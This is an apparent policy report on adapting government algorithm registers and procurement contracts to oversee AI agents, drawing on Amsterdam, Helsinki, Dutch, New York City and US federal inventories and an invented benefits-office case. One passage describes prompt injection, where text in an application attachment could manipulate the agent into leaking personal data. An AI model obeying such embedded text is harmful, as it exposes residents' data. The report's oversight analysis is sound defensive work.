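# Public algorithm registers and procurement rules as templates for overseeing AI agents

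## What algorithm registers, procurement rules and AI agents are

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government body uses, with a description of each. A procurement rule sets the terms on which such a body buys goods and services, and it can make payment conditional on disclosure, testing or control. Governments adopted both tools to oversee software that scores, sorts and predicts. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in 2020. US federal agencies compile a similar list each year, called the use case inventory, and buy AI on terms set by White House memos. Public bodies have since begun to buy AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and act through other software with limited human direction. Registers and procurement rules designed for the earlier software may not suit agents.

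Residents, journalists, auditors and council members can learn from a register that a system exists and then ask about it, but a register entry places no duty on the vendor. A contract does, and the vendor stands to lose money by ignoring it, though residents may never read it.

### How registers began

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's inputs included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended its benefit and opened an investigation. According to Amnesty's companion statement, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a civil servant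 had to review each flagged case by hand but had no information on why the score was high. Parents who asked which document was wrong or missing often got no answer. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and even a missing signature could leave a family with a large sum to repay at once. The affair became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

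The algorithm was only part of this. Amnesty also blames harsh recovery rules and the pressure on the tax authorities to seize enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection. A public register would not have changed those, but it could have reduced the secrecy. Parents, journalists and politicians had no way to get meaningful information about the model or even find out that it existed. Amnesty therefore asked for a public register. A January 2021 motion by Dutch members of parliament (Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues, 2021) also called for one, listing which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and on which datasets, so that everyone could watch for discrimination.

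Amsterdam and Helsinki were first, each opening a register in late September 2020. Saidot, a Finnish company that works on AI transparency, built both. The news site TheMayor.eu initially counted three algorithms in Amsterdam's register and five in Helsinki's. Amsterdam's were an image-recognition system that checks the licence plates of parked cars, a program that sorts residents' complaints about public space by the words in them, and a model that ranks reports of illegal holiday rentals. Four of Helsinki's were chatbots, and the fifth managed the library's collection. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reports that the entries covered the datasets, the processing, the risks and whether a human oversaw the tool. Almost all of the listed tools only produced an answer, a label or a ranking.

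The Dutch state later built the national register that parliament had wanted, and Amsterdam merged its own register into it on 1 January 2025. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,421 descriptions in April 2026 and 513 participating organisations in June. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, calls registration "just the starting point" in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). She says the work is debating safeguards and whether some applications should stop.

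New York City began with a law, which the council weakened before passing it. The original bill would have made city agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems. After the mayor's administration raised concerns about the vendors under contract, the council replaced that requirement with a task force, according to Greyerbiehl's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). The council passed the bill on 11 December 2017, and it became Local Law 49 (New York City Council, *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies*, 2018). The law required the task force to recommend, among other things, how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the public could learn enough to judge each system. Under the law's final clause, the city did not have to follow any of the recommendations or disclose proprietary information.

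The report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) called for more capacity, wider public discussion and formal management of such systems, but did not list the ones the city used. According to The Verge's *NYC’s algorithm task force was ‘a waste,’ member says*, members said they had to push even to get examples, and a proposal for information cards on individual algorithms failed. The member who called the task force "a waste" was Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group.

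Yearly reporting, the useful part, came afterwards. It began under the mayor's Executive Order 50 of 2019 and then passed to Local Law 35, according to a city official at a council hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025, up from 55 tools the year before. Another 39 agencies took part and reported none. The city relies on agencies to report on themselves, which state auditors raised as a concern in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

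### Informing the public and binding the seller

The fight over source code shows why a register alone is not enough when a government buys its software instead of writing it. Officials can publish only what the city knows and has the right to reveal, and the vendor has a large say in both. In comments to the task force, the AI Now Institute (2019) complained that many vendors obstruct transparency with broad proprietary claims, often without evidence that an inspection would hurt them competitively. The technology news site InfoQ (2018) reported that the mayor's office had used the same secrecy argument to keep mandatory reporting out of Local Law 49. InfoQ also reported that the law gave the city no clear way to change what the companies do.

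Frank Pasquale, a law professor whom InfoQ cites, argues that the city has more leverage than its vendors. That is most plausible before the city signs a contract. A vendor who wants the work may well agree to hand over test results or keep logs, but after signing, the vendor can refuse anything the contract does not require. Procurement rules oblige the city's buyers to ask for these terms before signing any contract, so disclosure does not depend on one official remembering to bargain for it.

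For human oversight, a city might state in its register that an employee reviews every rejection. If this is untrue, a journalist may find out and embarrass the city. In a contract, the city might require that the software hold back every rejection until an employee approves it. If the software fails to do so, the city can withhold payment or end the contract. The register still matters then, because without it nobody outside the office would know that there was a promise to check. The contract also binds only the firm that signed it, which often did not make the AI model inside the product.

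### How an agent differs from a scoring algorithm

One of New York's 86 tools is a good example of the older kind. The city's child-welfare agency can give an extra quality review to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and it chooses them with a model trained on closed cases. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each involved child's likelihood of substantiated allegations of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The agency ranks investigations by the highest score of any child involved, and the review team works down the list without seeing the scores. The model is easy to describe, though whether the agency should use it is open to dispute. It turns known data into a ranked list, and a description of it stays accurate until someone retrains it.

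An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. GAO's *AI Agents* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, which serves Congress, contrasts a chatbot that can answer a question about the status of an order with an agent that could work with other software to process a return. GAO adds that there is no universally agreed definition. The parts of an agent are still fairly standard. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from an ordinary application built on a language model, with written instructions and sometimes a memory of earlier interactions. An agent adds planning and tools, which are connections that let the model search a database, write to a file or make a payment. Each use of a tool is called a tool call.

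*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the software gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. The model generates each step based on the last result instead of following a fixed sequence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore take different paths, and concludes that whether a step is acceptable depends on the steps before it. Looking up a resident's income is routine, and so is sending a letter. But looking up one resident's income and then sending a letter about it to another resident is a data breach, and a rule that checks each step separately would miss it.

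*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 leading products, sets four tests for whether a system counts as an agent. The system must do most of its work without continuous user input. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things, with write access to a computer and a choice of tools. And it must be general enough to adapt to new tasks. The child-welfare model fails all four. The last test is a poor fit for government, because an agent that processes a single kind of benefit application might fail it and still do everything an overseer worries about. IMDA's looser definition, which requires some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal, covers that agent and suits public oversight better.

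IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of things the agent can do. It depends on the agent's tools and permissions, which are technical settings that fix what the agent can read, change or send. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent proceeds without a person. It ranges from a human approving every step to a human only observing, perhaps by auditing afterwards. An agent that runs unsupervised but can only read public web pages may worry an official less than a closely supervised one that can make payments.

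Agents can also hand work to other agents. In one common design, a supervising agent coordinates several specialised ones; in another, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for such coordinated groups. The main problem for overseers is that one agent's mistakes can spread to others. In IMDA's example, one agent makes up an inventory figure and the agents downstream order stock based on it.

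### What an overseer needs to know

For any agent in public service, it matters who is responsible for it, what it may do, what it did and how to stop it. What it may do and how to stop it hardly matter for a scoring model, because the model can only produce a score and officials can stop using its scores. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper, proposed more oversight for agents through real-time monitoring, activity logs and identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one.

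Responsibility for an AI agent is hard to assign because several firms help build it. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. When a business configures its own agent on another company's platform, both shape the result, but the platform company cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. IMDA therefore advises organisations to define explicitly what each party, including outside vendors, is responsible for.

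To establish what an agent may do, officials should check its permissions rather than rely on its instructions. An instruction such as "Do not send letters without approval" is only part of the model's input, and the model can fail to follow it. An agent with no connection to the letter system cannot send letters, so it does not need the instruction.

Agents have an advantage over human staff in record-keeping, because developers can build them to record their activities automatically and in detail (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). A useful record includes the agent's tool calls, the data it retrieved and the human approvals it received. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in only 10 of the 30 agents they studied, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or halt the agent, but four that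 run autonomously had none. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once, which an office will hesitate to do during the working day. These counts are based on public documentation up to the end of 2025, so some products may have features that the counts miss.

### An invented case: the benefits office

In a fictional example, a city benefits office buys an agent from a contractor to handle applications. The contractor's product relies on a model that another company, the model provider, trains and runs. The agent handles 400 applications each working day and makes about 25 tool calls on each. That comes to about 10,000 actions a day, or 2.5 million in a year of 250 working days. The agent has five tools.

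| Tool | What a call does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Reads applications and attachments | Nothing |
| Population register | Looks up address and household | Nothing |
| Income data | Looks up earnings | Nothing |
| Case file | Writes findings and notes | The city's own records |
| Letters | Sends post to applicants | What a resident is told, and may act on |

On a simple application, the agent reads the form, confirms the address, checks the income, records the result and sends a letter. On the next one, the surname on the form differs from the one in the population register, so the agent searches again, writes a note and asks the applicant for a document, although nobody programmed those extra steps.

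Three of the tools are read-only but still create risks. They supply the personal data that a misdirected letter would expose, and anyone can send text to the agent through the mailbox. IMDA warns of prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model manipulates the agent, for example into leaking data. An attachment to an application could contain such text.

There are too many actions for a person to check each one. At half a minute per action, checking a single day's work would take 83 hours, or the full working day of more than ten employees. If one action in a thousand goes wrong, the office has ten errors a day and 2,500 a year, some in its own files and some in letters already delivered to residents. In the childcare affair, a civil servant reviewed each flagged case, though with poor information. Here, the agent can send a letter without any employee having seen the file, unless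 the system blocks sending until the office approves.

A resident who gets a wrong letter will complain to the office. The office can turn to the contractor, and the contractor can turn to the model provider, but the office has no contract with the model provider.

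## Deciding which agents have to be listed

Before anyone can describe the benefits office's agent in a register, an official has to decide whether it belongs there. The current tests don't mention agents, and whether an agent is listed depends little on what it can do on its own. New York looks at how a tool affects the public, and the US government looks at what an agency uses AI for. The Dutch and Helsinki registers can include software that makes no decisions about people.

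### New York's three criteria

Local Law 35 requires each New York City agency to report every "algorithmic tool" it used at least once during the year. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation splits the City Council's definition of such a tool into three criteria, and a tool must meet all three.

- **Data analysis:** the tool derives from "machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics, or other similar methods of data analysis".
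- **Decision-making:** the agency uses it "to make or assist in making decisions about and implementing policies".
- **Public impact:** those policies "materially impact the rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests of the public".

The law leaves out basic software such as calculators, spreadsheets and electronic communications. It also leaves out tools that relate only to internal management, provided they do not materially affect the public.

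The technology office's worked examples are more helpful than the definition. An automated web form that applies eligibility rules fixed by state law does not qualify, even though it affects who gets a benefit, because applying fixed rules is not data analysis. A model that predicts which agency vehicles will break down does not qualify because it doesn't meet the public impact requirement. A chatbot that answers residents' questions qualifies because the office treats "generating information that is shared with the public" as a material impact in itself.

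The benefits agent must be listed under that standard because it runs on a language model, writes findings that bear on who gets money, and sends letters. The web-form example leaves a loophole, though. Suppose ordinary code in the contractor's product applies the benefit rules, while the agent only reads attachments, looks up incomes and files the results. The office could then argue that a fixed-rule form makes the decision and the AI only does clerical work. That argument should fail, since the law covers tools that "assist" and a misread payslip can change the outcome just as a wrong rule can. But agencies apply the test to themselves, so an official who would rather not report the agent could cite the web-form example.

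The exclusion for internal management is a bigger problem. City officials told the council in 2024 that not all uses of AI are algorithmic tools under the law, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The law's examples of internal management are "ordering office supplies or processing payments". An agent that pays the city's suppliers could therefore stay off the list, even though it spends public money.

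### The Dutch and Helsinki registers

The Dutch Algorithm Register gives each entry a publication category, such as "Impactful algorithms" or "Other algorithms". The second category is broad. It included eight of the ten most recently changed entries in early March 2026, among them a payroll and personnel platform and a tool that redacts sensitive details in documents. New York would probably treat the payroll platform as internal management and leave it out.

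The benefits agent would fit in the Dutch register, but its category is hard to predict. A system listed under "Impactful algorithms" helps process applications for short-stay Schengen visas, and one listed under "Other algorithms" lets residents apply online for their municipality's civil-affairs products and checks their personal data. Like the municipal system, the agent takes in applications, and like the visa system, it helps settle them. "Impactful" is the better label because the agent's findings can affect whether a resident gets paid.

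Helsinki did not limit its register to software that makes decisions about people, since the opening list was mostly chatbots. The benefits agent would easily qualify on that basis. It is less clear whether Helsinki would list an agent that only employees see, because residents could talk to four of the first five systems.

### The federal inventory

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the federal inventory for the White House, has agencies list uses of AI rather than tools. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Agencies must include uses that are still in development or on trial, as well as AI embedded in other software. When unsure, they should "err on the side of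 inclusion".

The exclusions are still large. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories, and the other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the work aims at an application for the agency, has an agreed path into its operations or already significantly influences decisions about individuals. The research exemption visibly affects the totals. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A NASA spokeswoman attributed the jump to previously unreported research uses and said the agency's actual use had not changed much.

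A federal agency that ran the benefits agent would have to report it, but perhaps only as part of a single line. OMB lets agencies report 20 widespread uses collectively, once for the whole agency. Most are office chores, such as summarising reports and improving prose, but the list also includes booking travel accommodation, managing social media posts and implementing security controls, all of which an agent could do by itself. An agency could use the same line to report an agent that changes its network's security settings and a program that only suggests the changes.

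Agencies cannot use collective reporting for high-impact AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. They also have testing duties for AI in this category. Suppose an employee approves every letter the benefits agent writes. The agency might claim that the employee's judgement is the principal basis for the decision and that the agent is merely "generating first drafts of documents", which is one of the 20 common uses. That claim would be weak, because the agent also looks up incomes and writes in the case file.

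Agencies already argue that some AI uses are not higher-risk because the AI is not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label. Agencies gave the principal-basis argument for more than half of them. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the analysis, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test suits agents much better, because an agent that found the income figure, wrote the case note and drafted the letter has shaped the decision even if a person approved it.

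### Assistants, added features and home-made agents

The benefits agent is a fairly easy case, because the city bought it as a separate product for a stated job. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no stated job, so whether a New York agency has to list it depends on what employees do with it. The city's youth department lists ChatGPT because its communications staff use it to shorten captions and adapt text to a reading level, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation. An office that used it only for internal notes would not have to list it. Some agencies list even minor uses. The environmental department listed Google Gemini after using the free version once to help make an app icon.

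Federal agencies can mostly list an assistant under the 20 common uses. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it means a few lines cover a great deal of activity. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had deployed at least one big chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop. If some of those employees connect the chatbot to case files or mailboxes, the agency need not change its inventory entry. Helsinki's chatbots served residents, so they are a poor guide to how the city would treat an assistant for staff. The Dutch register could easily include a staff assistant in its "other" category.

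The second hard case is an agent feature that an office switches on inside software it already has. OMB explicitly covers embedded AI. New York lists such features, including automatic captions in Zoom and the image generator in Photoshop, and a Dutch organisation could mention the feature in its entry for the whole platform. But the office can easily miss such a feature, because the supplier adds it in an update, with no purchase or contract to prompt a question about the register. If the product already has an entry, the change may get no more than a remark. For example, the Mayor's Office notes in its ChatGPT entry that OpenAI routinely updates the product.

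An email program that gains the ability to answer residents by itself is not exempt from New York's Local Law 35 just because it handles email. The law excludes "electronic communications", but that exclusion is for basic processes, and the technology office counts chatbots that answer the public. The wording makes this case especially awkward in New York, because an official could easily assume that anything inside an email program is exempt.

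The third case is an agent that an employee builds in an afternoon, such as an assistant that a caseworker connects to her mailbox to chase applicants for missing documents. This agent qualifies under Local Law 35 for the same reason a chatbot does, because its reminders reach the public, and a single use in the year is enough. If it only sorted her incoming mail, New York could treat it as internal management, and a federal agency could report it under "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails". The two versions differ only in the permission to send email, which she might grant in seconds without telling anyone. In the Netherlands and Helsinki too, the people who keep the register can list only the agents they have heard about, so finding the omissions is a job for auditors.

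Annual reporting adds a delay. New York's compiled report is due by 31 March and covers the previous calendar year, so an agent that an employee builds in January can run for almost 15 months before it appears. The report can also list tools that the city no longer uses. The city shut down its MyCity chatbot for residents and businesses in February 2026, but the March 2026 report lists it because the city used it in 2025.

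### What counts as one entry

Once an official decides to list an agent, they also have to decide what counts as one entry. New York mostly lists a tool once per agency, so ChatGPT has two entries and Microsoft Copilot has four. One of the ChatGPT entries covers four offices under the mayor. Voice to Vision, a system that sorts residents' comments on neighbourhood plans, has a single entry but runs on three models from two companies.

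The US International Trade Commission lists its AI uses by task. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has nine rows for Microsoft 365 Copilot, one for each kind of work, and each row gives the same range of 1 to 100 licences or users. Adding up the rows could count the same employee nine times. At least one entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register instead covers several systems together, giving a general overview of shape-recognition systems in Amsterdam.

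An entry for an agent could cover the underlying model, a configured agent (a model with particular instructions, tools and permissions), a use, a department's deployment or a single running copy. The invented case shows how much these options differ. Suppose the software starts a new copy for each of the 400 daily applications, and the agent has three uses: checking applications, keeping the case file and writing to applicants. A year later, the city's housing office adopts the agent for 100 applications a day, but without the letters tool.

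| What one entry stands for | Benefits office alone | With the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 1 |
| A configured agent | 1 | 2 |
| A use | 3 | 5 |
| A department's deployment | 1 | 2 |
| A running copy, counted over a year | 100,000 | 125,000 |

A register that lists models would be the shortest but also the least useful. New York's health department runs a staff assistant on GPT-4o, and the MyCity chatbot ran on it too. A single entry for GPT-4o would not show that one tool served employees and the other served the public. The model's name is still worth recording in each entry, so that officials can find every affected agent if the model has a fault.

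Listing every running copy of an agent is impractical. At a minute per entry, reading one year of entries for the benefits office's copies would take nearly 1,700 hours. Details of individual copies belong in the agent's action record.

Uses are the most natural unit for residents, who know they applied for housing support but not which software handled it. But counting by use splits an agent's permissions across rows. Access to income data would appear in the row for checking applications, and the ability to send post would appear in the row for letters. An agent with both permissions could send one resident's income data to another, and a reader could not see that risk from either row alone.

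The best unit to list is the configured agent, with a separate entry for each department that runs it. The housing office's version cannot send letters, so a description of the benefits office's version would be inaccurate for it. Even if the housing office had adopted the agent unchanged, a second entry would be useful because tenants need to know which office to complain to.

This choice creates much more work once employees build their own agents. If 1,000 caseworkers made one each, the register would gain more than eleven times as many entries as New York's current list, whose 86 entries already fill over 100 pages. Journalists and auditors can search a long list if it comes as a data file, and both New York and the federal government publish one. Writing the entries is a bigger problem, because officials would have to describe 1,000 small agents and keep the descriptions up to date,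 and rushed officials will write vague ones.

The federal approach of listing some uses individually and grouping the common ones on a shared line is sensible in outline. For agents, though, the division should depend on permissions, not the name of the task. An agent would get its own entry if it can change a resident's record, send anything outside the office or spend money. The office could group the remaining agents on one line, with a count and the name of the platform they run on. Under this rule, the caseworker's mail-sorter would share a line, and her document-chaser would need its own entry from the day she let it send messages. The office could also require an entry for any agent with access to personal data. That would cover read-only agents that might leak what they read, but also a large number of ordinary assistants.

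### Which agents the registers list now

New York's report for 2025 lists 86 tools and describes none of them as an AI agent. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) notes that critics call the list imperfect and that it runs from decades-old models for ambulance crews to recent versions of ChatGPT. The closest to an agent is probably Eureka!, a chatbot on the public schools' IT help desk that resets passwords and creates support tickets. It handles about 30 percent of its calls without passing them to a person. But it follows scripts for four kinds of request, so it does not plan its own steps.

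For the first time, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation asked agencies how autonomous each tool is. Agencies rated 40 tools "informative", meaning the tool does not act on its output, which employees can ignore. They rated 23 "supervised", meaning the tool acts only with an employee's permission, and 11 "monitored", meaning it acts unless an employee overrides it. They rated the remaining 12 "fully autonomous".

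None of the 12 tools with the top rating is an agent. Five caption or transcribe speech, two translate websites, and three answer questions from residents, pupils or teachers. One looks for floods in camera footage, and one estimates a pupil's chance of getting into a school. The system that sets traffic signals in midtown Manhattan has the lower rating "monitored". The scale measures whether a person comes between a tool's output and its effect, not how many steps the tool takes or what else it can access. Google Translate gets the top rating because it displays translations that nobody has checked.

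New York may well have had agents in 2025 that are not on the list. The entries for ChatGPT and Copilot mention drafting, editing and note-taking. An employee who used the same products for longer tasks with several tools would have had no obvious reason to report a new product.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's overview shows a publication category, any impact assessment and a status for each of its more than 1,400 entries. None of these fields separates agents from other software. The ten most recently changed entries include a chatbot but nothing described as an agent. None of the first five systems in Helsinki's register was an agent.

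The newest federal inventory, for 2025, is the largest of the lists, with 3,611 use cases according to Government Executive (2026). Government Executive reports 56 submitting agencies and growth of 105 percent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports 41 agencies and growth of 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Some of the agencies Brookings did not count may, like the trade commission, have submitted only a list of commercial products. About 9 percent of the uses had already been retired and many others were still on trial or in development, so the total is larger than the number in regular use. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact.

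Of the four, only the federal inventory has a clear place to mark an agent. Its form has an "AI Classification" field with options including "Agentic AI" and "Generative AI", according to DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*, an unofficial guide to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory. FedScoop breaks the government-wide total down by agency, topic and impact but gives no figure for agents. Anyone could produce one by filtering the published data, but it could omit some agents. The classification field is multiple choice, while OMB marks other fields "select all that apply", so an agency apparently has to pick one label for a system that both generates text and takes actions. The guide defines agentic AI as acting with "limited human oversight". If an employee had to approve each letter, an agency could plausibly list the benefits agent under "Generative AI", and it would not appear in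 a search for agents.

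## Writing a register entry for an agent

Once the benefits office decides to list its agent, an official has to fill in the register's form. Some of the questions work as well for an agent as for a scoring model, but others don't fit. The form also has no space for some of the most important information, such as which of the city's records the agent can change.

### What the forms cover

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers with much the same headings. *The Classification of Classifiers* (Gerwitz, 2020) lists Amsterdam's as datasets, data processing, non-discrimination, human oversight and risks. "Data processing" meant the system's logic, including its architecture, source code and performance. According to The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities*, entries also gave contact details for the official responsible. The City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* offers a quick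 overview or a more detailed description of each system, and invites feedback.

According to AI for Good, a United Nations programme, one of the first systems Helsinki listed was a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy. A pregnant resident who looked up its data, risks and human oversight would know most of what she needed, because the chatbot could only answer questions.

Amsterdam now uses the national form. The Dutch interior ministry's guide to it, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), explains 32 fields. Only six of the publicly visible fields must be filled in before an entry can be published: name, short description, organisation, status, contact and publication category. No law requires any of them. Non-discrimination no longer has its own heading and is now an example of a risk that officials might mention.

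New York's form has 18 elements, including new ones on autonomy and frequency of use.

| | Dutch standard | New York's report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goal, and how residents and businesses encounter the system | Purpose type and description |
| Data | Types of data and their sources | Training, input and output data |
| Logic | Input, working and output, and whether the system is self-learning | One computation type, such as scoring or ranking, and a description |
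| Human oversight | How people use, check and adjust the results | One of four autonomy ratings |
| Risks | Risks and how the organisation manages them | No question |
| Vendor | Name of the supplier | Name, type of arrangement and role |
| Contact | Email address or web page for questions | No contact, but a website if there is one |

New York agencies do not have to report what they paid for a tool, how long the contract runs or whether the vendor uses subcontractors, a city official confirmed to the council (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements*). The price would help residents judge whether a tool is worth having, but for an agent the subcontractors matter more, because the model provider is often one of them.

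### What readers learn from real entries

The Algorithm Register's *Application form Bbz* describes an Amsterdam system that does a similar job to the benefits agent, handling self-employed people's applications for income support. The software compares an applicant's answers with sources such as tax data, the population register and the trade register. If everything matches and the applicant meets certain conditions, the software grants the benefit without an employee's involvement. About 5 percent of applications are granted this way. Employees handle the rest, so the software cannot refuse anyone. Enforcement staff checked a quarter of the automatic grants and found no errors.

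An applicant could work out from this entry roughly how the software would treat her. She could also notice an apparent contradiction. According to the entry, age plays no role in the decision tree, yet applicants must be over 18 and below the state pension age. There may be a simple explanation, such as a separate age check, but people can only ask about it because the entry is detailed.

New York's entry for the MyCity chatbot is less detailed. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation gives the chatbot's sources and model and discloses that no employee checked its answers. The entry doesn't include how often the answers were wrong, because none of the 18 elements covers errors or tests. The vendor field lists Microsoft and the consultancy EY. OpenAI, which made the model, appears only because someone mentioned it in the description.

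The chatbot's computation type is "Ranking", which the city defines as selecting items from a collection and putting them in order. That label is odd for software that writes text. The youth department chose "Data transformation" for ChatGPT, the category for anything that fits nowhere else. The benefits agent would probably go in that category too.

The closest thing to an agent in Amsterdam's Algorithm Register is *Google Gemini (security learning model)*, which monitors the city's network for attacks and can respond automatically by following set playbooks. A misjudgement could temporarily cut employees or equipment off from IT services. Under "Human intervention", the city describes two software assistants that summarise events and help write playbooks, but does not say who approves the automatic responses. It describes human review under "Risk management" instead, where it says that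 a human team assesses cases in the top two priority levels. It is unclear whether anyone looks at the others.

Other fields in the entry are no better. The entry lists the provider as "Google Gemini" and mentions the consultancy Accenture only as the collector of the data. The source code link leads to a Google blog post introducing the product, and the impact assessment link leads to a file on the city's internal SharePoint. An employee who lost access to her account could learn from the entry that software might have done it, but not whom to ask to restore her access.

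### Which fields still work

The purpose, responsible office, legal basis and contact carry over to agents almost unchanged. The logic, data and human oversight fields need different questions.

Amsterdam could publish the conditions in its benefits form because the software applies the same ones every time. Nobody can list the benefits agent's steps in advance, so its entry should explain its task, what it may not do and when it hands a case to an employee. Dutch officials must also state whether a system is self-learning. For the benefits agent, whose model does not retrain itself, "no" could be accurate but still mislead readers if the agent keeps notes that change how it handles the next case.

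Officials should list all the data the agent can look up, since it may search more widely on a difficult case than on a simple one. They should also state where the data go, which an applicant may well care about more than the name of a dataset. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, explains in its own AI register that the language model it uses on customer feedback runs on Kela's computers and that customer data stay there.

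The description of human oversight needs the most rewriting. For ChatAmsterdam, a chatbot for city staff, Amsterdam explains in the Algorithm Register that the user always stands between an answer and the task it is for. That describes a chatbot well but would be false for an agent that writes directly in a case file. New York's autonomy ratings are also a poor fit because an agency must choose one for the whole tool. Suppose the benefits agent looks up incomes without asking, writes notes that a caseworker can correct, and holds decision letters until a caseworker approves them. The lookups are "fully autonomous", the notes are arguably "monitored", and the letters are "supervised". Officials should rate each permission separately, because any single rating would be wrong about most of what the agent does.

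### What the AI Agent Index adds

Researchers have gone further than governments in working out how to describe agents. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of deployed agents, *The AI Agent Index*, and found that developers published a lot about capabilities but little about safety. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues covered fewer products in more depth. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that passed their tests for agency, had many users or a major developer, and worked without programming. Thirteen are business platforms, twelve are chat applications and five operate mainly through a browser.

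The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, and a second researcher reviewed every answer. They did not test the products. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, but companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

In the AI Agent Index, 227 of the 1,350 fields had no public information. Safety information was missing far more often, with 135 of 240 fields empty. For business platforms, which a benefits office would be most likely to buy, 66 percent of the safety fields were empty, against 44 percent for chat applications. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. According to the index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures,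 study finds* attributes part of this to developers who concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

A city cannot fill in its register from the vendor's website, but it could get unpublished test results by requiring disclosure in the contract.

The Index is a good source of fields that registers lack. Its fields cover the model, what the agent can observe, what it can act on, its memory, which actions need approval and how to stop it. The answers can be short, and those in the Index average 14 words. For Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, the approval field lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder. The stop field records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time.

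A city cannot simply copy the Index, because the Index describes what a product can do, while a register entry should describe the settings the office has chosen. In the same entry, for example, Staufer and colleagues give Claude Code a range of autonomy levels, from close to a simple chatbot up to taking several steps without approval, because the user can switch on automatic approval.

The Index's field on communication between agents needs some adaptation. It records which standards an agent supports, but a resident needs to know whether the agent may start or instruct other agents. If the benefits agent could pass a case to a second agent with its own permissions, a list of the first agent's five tools would not cover everything that could be done with the case.

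The other is the date the system last changed. The Dutch register shows a date of last change, but it records when someone edited the description. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists dozens of systems with a last change between 9 and 17 September 2025, presumably because officials were tidying up their entries, not because all the systems had changed. New York does better by requiring agencies to report whether and how they updated a tool during the year. An agent's entry needs the dates when its description and its software last changed, so that a reader can see whether the description is older than the software.

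Some of this could be automated. Officials manually write the entries in NYC Open Data's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, the data file for New York's list. But 20 of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so a contractor could probably export a list of connected tools into a register. That list would not establish the agent's permissions, so the city would have to check those in its own access settings.

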